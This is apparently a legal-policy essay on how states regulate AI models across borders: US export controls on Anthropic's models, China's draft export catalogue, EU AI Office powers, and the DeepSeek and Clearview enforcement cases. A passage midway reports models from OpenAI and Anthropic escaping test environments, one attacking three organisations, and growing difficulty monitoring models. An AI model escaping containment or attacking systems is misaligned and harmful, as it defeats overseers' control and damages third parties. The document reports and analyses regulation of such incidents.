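On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The full licence requirement still applied to Fable 5. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners.

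A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). International access returned on 1 July.

### Whether remote use is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries. He did not use ECCN 4E091, which was still formally on the list but would not have helped him much, because the 2025 rule did not restrict remote use.

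The U.S. Commerce Department treated a foreign customer's API access as a "release" of controlled technology, even though the customer never receives the weights. Under the same concept, a conversation with a foreign colleague can count as an export.

Mayer Brown describes this as novel and gives several reasons to doubt it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked that power. The regulations also define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement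 covered every foreign person, including Canadians. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities and remained available. At a hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler acknowledged that there had been no interagency review and said that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The statute's reference to *interim* controls gives his answer some support, since a temporary measure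 may have to come before a long consultation.

The policy case for the order is stronger than the legal one. Controlling where the weights are kept makes sense as a protection against theft, but an intelligence officer can get working attack code from the model's answers without having the weights. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing a risk. It also suggests a narrower reading of the order, in which Commerce was targeting these offensive outputs and not claiming power over AI models in general. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a transparent process set out in statute, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

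The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not rely on the disputed theory in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. The rule requires a licence to send chips to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, or to start using chips in one for that purpose. It does not cover access to models. Developers in the United States therefore have no published test for when a foreign customer's use of a model needs a licence, although Commerce has once demanded one by letter.

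### China's proposed controls

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Since 2020 it has restricted technology for recommending content based on users' data, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The proposal would, for example, ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities (Xie and Huang, Xinhua, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

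For large models, the draft uses thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) or a capability among the top ten in the world, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary adds that Chinese lawyers who took part in the consultations are waiting for clearer practical guidance. They have reason to want it, since a strong general-purpose model can also find software vulnerabilities.

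Under the commerce ministry's draft, an export occurs when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad is an export, but offering it through an API, a website or an app is not, and neither is putting a lightweight version on users' devices. A company that installs the model on its own cloud abroad gets a licence automatically. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and others whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models. The draft does not go that far. It distinguishes between transferring a model file and letting people use the model in nearly the same way as the American rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned and then went beyond.

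China's draft also exempts models whose weights are already public, and Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that developers who publish weights in future can get automatic licences. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a model of the size the draft covers, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and which the company promised in July to release openly. Once its weights are public, K3 is outside the proposed controls. Moonshot would need a licence to install a closed successor for a bank in Jakarta.

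American and Chinese rules would treat a model trained offshore differently. If the four Chinese engineers had trained a large enough model in Malaysia and left it there, the 2025 American rule would have covered the weights because the model was trained on Nvidia chips. The Chinese draft would probably not cover the weights, since they would never have been in China, although the engineers might have exported the training methods. In fact, the engineers took the weights home, so sending them abroad again would be an export from China.

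The consultation closed on 15 November, but one duty took effect immediately. Under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a company must register with the commerce ministry before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there. It must also register if a foreign buyer takes control of the technology's owner, so a change of control can count as an export even if no files are transferred. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October and gone on to publish models or license them abroad.

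### Weights as technology and weights as data

A file of weights can be controlled technology and personal data at the same time, and the two classifications have different consequences.

| | GDPR transfer rules | US export controls | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Protect the people the data is about | Protect national security and foreign policy | Protect national security and prevent misuse |
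| What brings weights within the rules | Personal data about anyone | In 2025, over 10²⁶ operations; in June 2026, a letter naming the model | Size, computation or capability, or training on sensitive state data |
| Remote use from abroad | A transfer if it opens personal data to another organisation | Free under the 2025 rule; an export under the June letter | Not an export |
| Weights already published | Still personal data for holders who can identify people | Outside the controls | Outside the controls |

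Export controls can depend on what a model is able to do, a trigger for safety purposes that Chapter V of the GDPR lacks. Training computation is an imperfect measure of a model's abilities, because distillation can produce a capable model with less computation. A letter that names the model avoids this problem, but other developers cannot tell from it where the limit is.

Under the American approach, it does not matter what the weights contain, whereas China's draft would control exports based on a model's training data. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the ministries would ban the export of any model trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of state data, and restrict any trained on "important data", however small the model. They would not need to establish whether the model had memorised anything, which avoids the dispute between Hamburg's commissioner and the EDPB over what weights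 contain. However, the rule would also cover models that retain none of the data. A European legislator could write a similar rule for personal data, but it would cover nearly every large language model.

Neither approach recovers a copy already abroad. The GDPR's standard clauses do oblige the recipient to delete or return the data. A new American licence requirement lets BIS forbid a foreign holder from passing the file on, but does not by itself oblige the holder to delete a copy it received lawfully. If the original export broke the rules, anyone who knows this and keeps, uses or forwards the copy also commits a violation. Anthropic could shut its foreign customers out within hours because it had kept the weights. If those customers had held their own copies, Lutnick's letter could have stopped only further transfers.

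Publishing a model's weights permanently ends American export control over them, but the GDPR can still bind new holders, such as the Berlin clinic. In this respect, data protection law is the better template for safety duties.

Governments can attach conditions to export licences, and a safety regime could borrow this feature. The 2025 exception required foreign holders to store weights securely, and a licence could also require them to keep safety filters in place or report accidents. But the exporting government chooses the conditions for its own security. The woman in Leipzig could not use a breach of an American licence to claim compensation, and she could not have objected if Washington had withdrawn the chatbot. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that in June businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They recommend that such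 countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve.

Export controls can restrict foreign regulators as well as foreign customers. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation. If Commerce sent another letter like the one of 12 June, an American developer would need a licence from Washington before it could give the Commission's evaluators access.

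## What a regulator can do alone against a developer abroad

A regulator in Brussels cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without American consent, but it can act on whatever the developer has or wants in the EU, such as an agent, a subsidiary, paying customers or a place in an app store. A developer that neither has nor wants any of these can ignore most of what the regulator does.

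### A representative inside the EU

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose AI model on the market there. The representative is a person or company with a written mandate to deal with regulators on the provider's behalf. It checks the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* describes much the same role for high-risk AI systems. A representative who believes the provider is breaking the Act can resign and must then tell the authorities, which alerts them to a possible breach.

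The regulator can get an address and documents from the representative, but hardly any money, because the Commission's fines under Article 101 fall on the provider. The GDPR also requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative. In 2021 the High Court in London held that a claimant could not sue a GDPR representative for the company's breaches.

Some developers ignore the duty to appoint a local representative. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com, which published people's addresses and phone numbers, €525,000 for having no representative in the EU. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local agent, but the fine for not doing so is at most 30 million won, about $20,000. The EU exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from this duty. The AI Office may therefore have nobody in the EU to contact about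 many of the models that are hardest to withdraw.

### Information and access to the model

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It prefers to begin with informal talks that it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks are not enough, Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or other means, including source code, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

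The AI Office's powers under the EU AI Act do not depend on the provider having an office in the EU. The Act doesn't let the AI Office search a provider's premises, so the Office relies on the provider's wish to keep selling in Europe. Another government can still obstruct the Office, for example when Chinese law forbids a developer to hand over records or the US government requires a licence before foreigners may use a model.

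On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) and covered subjects including cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

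In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

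According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It has not yet fined a provider or ordered one to withdraw a model under these powers.

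The AI Office may struggle to check the answers it gets. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU employ at least 160 people on this work by 2030. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify the computing power a provider used and the results of its tests.

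### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the AI Office can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can require the provider to restrict the model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The provider may instead offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities often settle cases in a similar way.

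An order to withdraw a model works only while the provider, or a data centre in the EU, controls the weights. A provider that has published them can take down its own download page but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

Withdrawal also protects only people who would have used the model in Europe. If a model is good at breaking into computer networks, somebody in another country can still use it against a hospital in Leipzig. An order to change the model would help more, and a provider may change it everywhere if maintaining two versions is expensive. But it may instead leave Europe and change nothing.

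### Fines

Article 101 caps a fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap only when turnover exceeds €500 million. Christoph estimates that the cap for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined €15 million, half its turnover, though the Commission has to keep the fine proportionate. Article 101 applies the same 3% to refusals to provide information or access, although Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for them.

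Maximum fines are higher under the GDPR (4%) and the Digital Services Act (6%), the EU's law on online platforms. California's SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation, which a large developer could treat as a running cost.

The AI Office may still be able to fine a developer that leaves the EU market and later returns. Under draft procedural rules, it would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

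The European Commission can fine a provider that has no assets in the EU, but it would have to collect the fine abroad, where courts rarely enforce another state's penalties. If the provider has assets in the EU, the Commission can collect without foreign help. Its decisions are enforceable in every member state, so bailiffs can seize the provider's bank balance in Dublin or money a German customer owes it.

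### App stores, hosts, payment firms and local users

When a regulator cannot reach the developer, it can turn to companies in its own country that connect the developer to users. Apple and Google, for instance, run their European app stores through Irish companies.

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act lets anyone, including an authority, notify a platform of illegal content. The platform must consider the notice carefully but may reject it. A platform that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. A notice establishes that knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A notice about a counterfeit handbag may meet this test, but one about unlawful data transfers is less likely to, because the platform would have to assess the law of the receiving country.

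Product safety authorities have stronger powers. If an AI system poses a serious risk and nothing else will stop it, they can order a website to remove the offer. If the website does not obey, they can require internet providers to restrict access to it. Users can get round the restriction with a virtual private network, but many will not bother.

Payment firms could cut off a developer's income. Germany's gambling regulator can already forbid banks and payment companies from handling money for unlicensed operators. The AI Act contains no such rule, and adding one would have little effect on a free chatbot.

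The regulator has the most power over local deployers. It can inspect or fine a Leipzig hospital, or order it to stop using a chatbot, without the developer's consent. A government can also restrict what its own staff use, as Australia and Taiwan did in early 2025 when they barred DeepSeek's service from official devices.

### Three regulators and DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025 as downloadable weights and offered it through a free app and website. The app reached millions of people within days. It stored their data in China, which gave data protection authorities a reason to act.

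Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first, asking DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data on servers in China (Garante, *IA*). DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, according to the Garante's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered two DeepSeek companies in China to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy within the DeepSeek service. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), is addressed to those two companies and not to any app store or internet provider.

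Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* explains that the app was no longer available in the Italian stores on the day of the order, but people could still reach the website. The order therefore cannot have made the app unavailable, though the earlier request may have contributed. The Garante used the continued access to the website as evidence that DeepSeek was serving Italians, so the GDPR applied and DeepSeek needed a representative in the EU. A year later DeepSeek gave Italy's competition authority binding commitments to warn users more clearly about invented answers, which suggests that it will deal with a European regulator when the remedy is easy to carry out.

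On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to either remove its apps from the German stores, stop transferring data to China or make the transfers lawful. DeepSeek did none of these. It had no branch in the EU, as The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores* notes, so on 27 June the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) sent Apple and Google notices under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. The commissioner had first coordinated with other German authorities, including the agency that applies the Act, according to Information Security Buzz.

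The notices did not remove the app, because that decision belonged to Apple and Google. Google said it was reviewing its notice. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this method makes the two companies judge complex data protection disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one member state but remain acceptable in another because of non-binding notices. The objection is fair, although Berlin had few better options after the company ignored it. A binding order to the stores would have avoided the problem, but the commissioner would have needed the power to issue one.

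South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got further. After it made inquiries, DeepSeek appointed a local agent, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025. The website stayed open, and people who already had the app could keep using it. In April the Commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, though DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts by then. The Commission recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts deleted and establish a lawful basis for future transfers. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

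The Korean commission had no more power over a company in China than the Italian or German authority did. It succeeded because DeepSeek wanted to return to Korean app stores and the commission asked for changes that DeepSeek could make without giving up the service.

### The service stopped and the weights did not

None of the three authorities ordered anything about the weights, which remained available for download throughout. Microsoft had added R1 to its cloud service the day before the Italian order. DeepSeek published an updated R1 on 28 May, three weeks after the Berlin request, and people in Berlin could download it. The full model needs a powerful server, but DeepSeek had also published smaller models trained on R1's answers, and the smallest ran on a laptop.

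Anyone with a copy of R1's weights could offer Italians a chatbot without DeepSeek's involvement, and doing so would not have broken the Italian order or been the violation that Berlin alleged. The complaint was about where DeepSeek's service sent people's data. When a German company runs R1 in Frankfurt, its users' prompts stay there, which removes that privacy problem. But if the authorities had been concerned that R1 gave dangerous medical advice, stopping the app would have left the danger in every other copy.

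### Which controls on use a single state can require

A state that cannot recall a model's weights can still regulate how people use the model. Ansari rates twenty controls on inference for technical readiness. Some monitor what users do, some verify facts such as which model a provider is running, and the rest enforce limits. For fifteen of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Ansari also considers how each control would work under regulation by a single state, agreements between states, industry self-regulation, and rules for marketplaces and platforms.

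A state can order a provider within its reach to adopt a control that is already in use. Ansari points out that it cannot create shared certification bodies or mutual recognition on its own. This hinders verification most. If a foreign provider tells the AI Office that it is running the tested version of a model, someone the Office trusts has to confirm that in the foreign data centre.

The ratings measure whether the technology exists and provide little evidence of whether it would survive resistance. Ansari finds no control adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings also describe large commercial providers, so they are of little use for judging controls on models run on private computers. A second person rated seven of the controls and gave five the same rating, which is reassuring but a small check.

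Ansari notes that cloud companies could identify their customers and keep records, as banks do. This is easier for training than for inference, because a training customer rents many processors for weeks while an inference customer may be a program sending thousands of short requests. Monitoring each request also intrudes on users' privacy, so data protection law may limit what a safety regulator can require.

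### A developer with nothing in the country

If a company with no European staff, assets or representative offers a free medical chatbot to Germans from its own website, the AI Office can demand documents, order withdrawal and impose a fine, but the company can ignore every letter. The regulator's practical options are to work through app stores, internet providers and local businesses that build on the model, and this can shrink a mass-market service considerably. Ignored orders still have some value, because a Berlin firm that adopts the model after a published finding cannot plausibly claim it knew of no problem.

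The prospect of being shut out of Europe matters more to a developer that expects to expand there than to one that never intends to earn money there. The first may also have to pay old fines when it enters the market.

### An anonymous user with open weights

If someone downloads a model and runs it at home, the regulator does not know who or where the user is. Even if it did, the GDPR and the AI Act largely exempt purely personal use. A regulator can ask the site that hosts the weights to remove them, and Hugging Face would have to take an order seriously because it has staff in Paris. Removal stops new downloads from that page, but other sites may hold copies, and the user still has theirs.

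If someone uses a model to commit a crime, the police can investigate as usual. To prevent the harm, regulators have to act before publication, by requiring the developer to test the model and justify releasing it. The AI Act requires testing for models with systemic risk, but a foreign developer that ignores the Act can publish anyway.

Open weights make inspection easier, because a regulator can download the model without asking anyone. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's research centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, 2026). ENISA got access to Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

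### A dangerous model that never leaves the company

If a foreign company lets only its own researchers use its most powerful model, a European regulator has no customers to protect and no app to remove. The company often has no duty under the AI Act either, because the Act mostly applies when a model is supplied and exempts research before release.

The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic concerns models that escaped during testing. Stanciuc reports that the Commission's theory may be that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. The companies can argue that the research exemption would mean little if an accident during research removed it. The Commission can answer that a provider already on the EU market must manage the systemic risks of its models, and that a model's ability to escape a test environment is evidence about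 those risks. This argument is strongest if the escaped model belongs to the same family as one on sale. OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, which at least shows that it thought reporting was prudent.

The AI Office could ask both companies questions because they sell other models in Europe. It could not compel a company that sells nothing there to answer, and it might never learn that the model existed. The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with providers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), which may be its best source in such cases.

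If the model breaks into a computer in Germany, German criminal law applies wherever the company is, because the attack took effect in Germany. But hacking offences generally require intent, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove if the model had acted against its instructions. The suspects would also still be abroad.

### Whether calling weights personal data would help

Classifying a model's weights as personal data would give European authorities somewhat more power over companies that hold them in Europe, but very little more over a developer abroad.

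| Power under the GDPR | What it would add | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on transfers | Could keep a copy held in the EU from going to a particular country | Does not stop a model from coming in |
| Deletion order | Could bind every company in the EU that holds the weights | Needs someone in the EU to obey it, and private users are exempt |
| Fine | A ceiling of 4% of turnover, against 3% under the AI Act | The authority still needs assets to seize |
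| Complaints and lawsuits | Anyone whose data a model has memorised could start a case | People whom the model harms in other ways could not |

The right to complain may be the most useful of these. The AI Office has a small staff and chooses its own cases, whereas data protection authorities must handle complaints from individuals, and campaign groups such as noyb know how to bring them. There are also many data protection authorities, and Italy's acted against DeepSeek within days.

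All three authorities in the DeepSeek cases relied on what the service did with its users' data, which is personal on any view, so the cases did not depend on whether the model's weights are also personal data. Classifying the weights that way would have let the authorities also act against companies that had downloaded R1, but it would not have made DeepSeek answer Berlin's letter.

The GDPR would not solve the hard cases either. A developer without European assets can ignore a GDPR fine as easily as an AI Act fine, and home users are exempt. The GDPR also usually does not cover a foreign company that keeps its model private.

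The powers would also belong to the wrong authority for safety purposes, because a data protection authority has to justify an order by a breach of data protection law. If it ordered the deletion of a model mainly because the model could help someone make poisons, the developer could challenge the order as a misuse of power. The developer could also escape the order by removing the personal data, as it could with the transfer rules.

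Treating model weights as personal data would also make safety work harder. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would need a legal ground under the GDPR to test a downloaded model, as would a university to keep old weights for research. Sending a fine-tuned copy to a partner institute outside the EU could require a transfer mechanism. These obstacles are manageable, since the GDPR makes some allowance for research and public tasks, but they would hinder people who examine dangerous models more than those who ignore regulators.

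A regulator can still act against anyone in its territory who holds a copy of the model, and product safety law already provides part of this power. Under the AI Act, national authorities can order a Berlin clinic to stop using a chatbot that presents a risk, whether or not the chatbot's weights contain personal data. The Act gives them no clear equivalent power over a company that only stores a dangerous model's weights or passes them on. A legislature could close that gap by letting the safety regulator order companies in its territory to delete a named model, based on what the model can do.

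## Enforcement that needs another country's help

A law ordering companies to delete a named model would bind only holders within the country that passed it. If the developer keeps the model on a server in Texas and has nothing in Europe, a European authority needs an American court or agency to enforce its order. American courts often help foreign private claimants collect money, but almost never help foreign regulators do so.

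### Private debts and public fines

Suppose the woman in Leipzig wins €50,000 in a German court, and the European Commission fines the same company €15 million under the AI Act. She can take her judgment to a court in Texas, which may order the company to pay without trying the case again. *The United States Signs the Judgments Convention* (2022), on the litigation blog Letters Blogatory, describes American courts as enforcing ordinary foreign civil judgments "quite liberally". The Texas court would almost certainly refuse to enforce the Commission's fine, because Texas, like most American states, has adopted a uniform statute on foreign money judgments that excludes taxes, fines and other penalties.

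English courts make the same distinction. In the UK Supreme Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2023), Lord Lloyd-Jones preferred the explanation that collecting a tax extends the sovereign power that imposed it, and that no state may exercise such power in another's territory without consent. American judges have tended instead to reason that ruling on another government's public law could cause embarrassment between the two states.

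A regulator cannot avoid the rule by having someone else sue. In a 1950 Irish case, the liquidator of a Scottish company whose only creditor was the tax authority sued the company's former director for money. The judge looked at the substance of the claim and refused it because the whole sum would go to pay a foreign tax debt.

A state can still sue abroad as the victim of an ordinary wrong. Denmark's tax authority alleged that it had been tricked into paying about £1.44 billion in refunds to people who owned no Danish shares. Since these people owed no tax, the authority was asking for its own money back, and the UK Supreme Court let the claim proceed. On the same reasoning, a German public hospital could sue in Texas if an American model had wrecked its computer network. A safety regulator would usually have no such claim, because it has lost nothing itself.

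Governments can also agree by treaty to collect each other's public debts, and many have done so for taxes. The EU and the United States have no such treaty for data protection or AI fines.

### The Hague Convention and what it leaves out

The main worldwide treaty on private judgments is the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), from the intergovernmental Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH). It requires courts in participating states to enforce each other's civil judgments, including final orders to do or stop something, without reopening the merits. American statutes on money judgments do not cover such orders. A court may refuse on listed grounds, such as fraud or a conflict with its country's public policy, and may decline to enforce punitive damages.

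The Convention excludes much of what matters for AI. It does not apply to administrative matters or law enforcement, so it does not help a regulator enforce a fine abroad. It also excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, so it would probably not help GEMA or a person whose data a model had memorised. *Conclusion of the HCCH Judgments Convention* notes that the exclusion of intellectual property followed considerable discussion.

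According to HCCH, the treaty binds the UK, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro, Andorra and every EU member except Denmark. The United States signed in March 2022 but has not ratified. China, India and South Korea have not signed. In a comment on EAPIL's *The US Signs the Hague Judgments Conventions* (2022), Louise Ellen Teitz notes that the United States signed a related Hague treaty in 2009 but never ratified it, largely because Americans could not agree whether federal or state law should implement it.

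Even if the United States ratified the Convention, the judgment of the woman in Leipzig might not qualify for enforcement there. For physical injury, a judgment qualifies if the act or omission "directly causing such harm" occurred in the country whose court decided the case, wherever the harm occurred. The company would say that it built and ran the model in Texas. She would have to show that the relevant act was offering the chatbot in Germany, the same argument she needed to make about which safety rules count. Her judgment would also qualify if the company had defended the case on the merits without contesting the German court's jurisdiction. If it doesn't qualify under the Convention, she can still rely on Texas law.

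### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police and security agencies. A customer uploads a picture and receives similar faces with links to where they appeared. The company says it has gathered more than 60 billion images. Regulators in five European countries have fined it.

| Country | Date of the fine | Amount |
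|---|---|---|
| Italy | Early 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The four EU countries' fines total about €96 million. Clearview had paid none of this by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom with the Italian outlet IrpiMedia. Greece tried to serve its decision through its consulate in New York, but an internal document of September 2024 records that no company representative came to collect it. Greece's tax authority would normally collect such a fine, but it had nothing to seize because Clearview does no business there. Two officials told Solomon that the Greek regulator had imposed the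 maximum fine for its symbolic weight and did not expect payment.

Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it has no place of business or customers in the EU and does nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. It was disputing the EU's power to make rules for it, and each regulator rejected the argument. Clearview did not challenge the EU decisions in court, so no judge in those countries has ruled on the argument.

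The regulators have looked for other ways to enforce their decisions against Clearview. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could be fined for using Clearview's service, and began investigating whether the company's directors are personally liable. France's authority reportedly approached the US Federal Trade Commission. Under a 2006 statute the FTC can share evidence with foreign regulators and investigate on their behalf, but it cannot collect their fines.

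In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. A prosecution could target the company's managers personally, particularly if they travelled to Europe, whereas the fines apply only to the company. The possible penalties include jail (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025).

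Americans whose faces were in Clearview's database got much further with a class action under an Illinois law that requires companies to obtain consent before collecting face scans. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave them a claim to a 23% stake in the company. The court's ability to reach Clearview's property explains the difference more than the strictness of the law does.

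### The British ruling on jurisdiction

Clearview contested its fine in only one European country, the UK. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the data protection regulator, ruled in Clearview's favour. It accepted that the company's activities were within the law's territorial reach, but held that they fell outside the law's subject matter because the customers were foreign police and security agencies.

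The regulator appealed and won on three of its four grounds, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), decided on 6 October, gives the reasoning. The exception for activities outside EU law covers matters that member states have kept for themselves, and a private company does not qualify for it merely by selling to foreign governments. Automatically collecting and sorting data for later profiling can count as monitoring people's behaviour, even if nobody watches them. A company's processing can also be "related to" monitoring that its customers carry out.

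A Texan company with no British customers might train an AI model on photographs of people in Britain and sell it to a foreign firm that uses it to track them. On the Upper Tribunal's reading, British law could apply to the Texan company's own handling of the photographs.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law, but in December 2025 it allowed the company to appeal on jurisdiction. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the grounds using the written argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, so the account comes from one side. Clearview denies both that it monitors anyone and that its processing relates to its customers' monitoring. It also argues that the law does not cover such processing when it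 is part of a service to a foreign state. Privacy International replies that only a state can claim the protection given to states.

Clearview also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Its former chief executive had earlier said that it was impossible to delete only French residents' data, because nobody can tell citizenship from a public photograph. If that is right, Clearview could obey a British deletion order only by deleting far more than British faces. A developer ordered to remove data about one country's residents from a model's weights would have a similar objection.

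If the regulator wins, the First-tier Tribunal still has to decide the merits. The case can settle how far British law extends, but even if the tribunal upholds the fine, the company is in the United States and the ruling cannot make an American court collect the fine.

### Would an American court enforce the Munich order?

GEMA is a private claimant, so the rule against enforcing foreign public law does not apply to it. Its difficulty is that much of what it won in Munich is an injunction, including the order against using its songs for training in the United States. Suno is based in Massachusetts, whose statute on foreign judgments covers awards of money. A judge there could enforce a foreign injunction out of comity, or courtesy to the German court, but would not have to.

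American courts have resisted orders of this kind. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove certain search results worldwide, and a federal judge in California then blocked enforcement in the United States because the order conflicted with an American statute protecting online services. An American judge has at least as much reason to object to a foreign order about copying that happened in the United States and is governed by American copyright law, when American courts are already considering the same company's training.

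If Suno disobeys, the German court can impose fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. That money goes to the German state, so an American court would probably treat it as a penalty. French courts instead make the sum payable to the claimant. In 2016, a US federal appeals court held that one such award, €2 million over photographs of Picasso's works, could be enforced in California.

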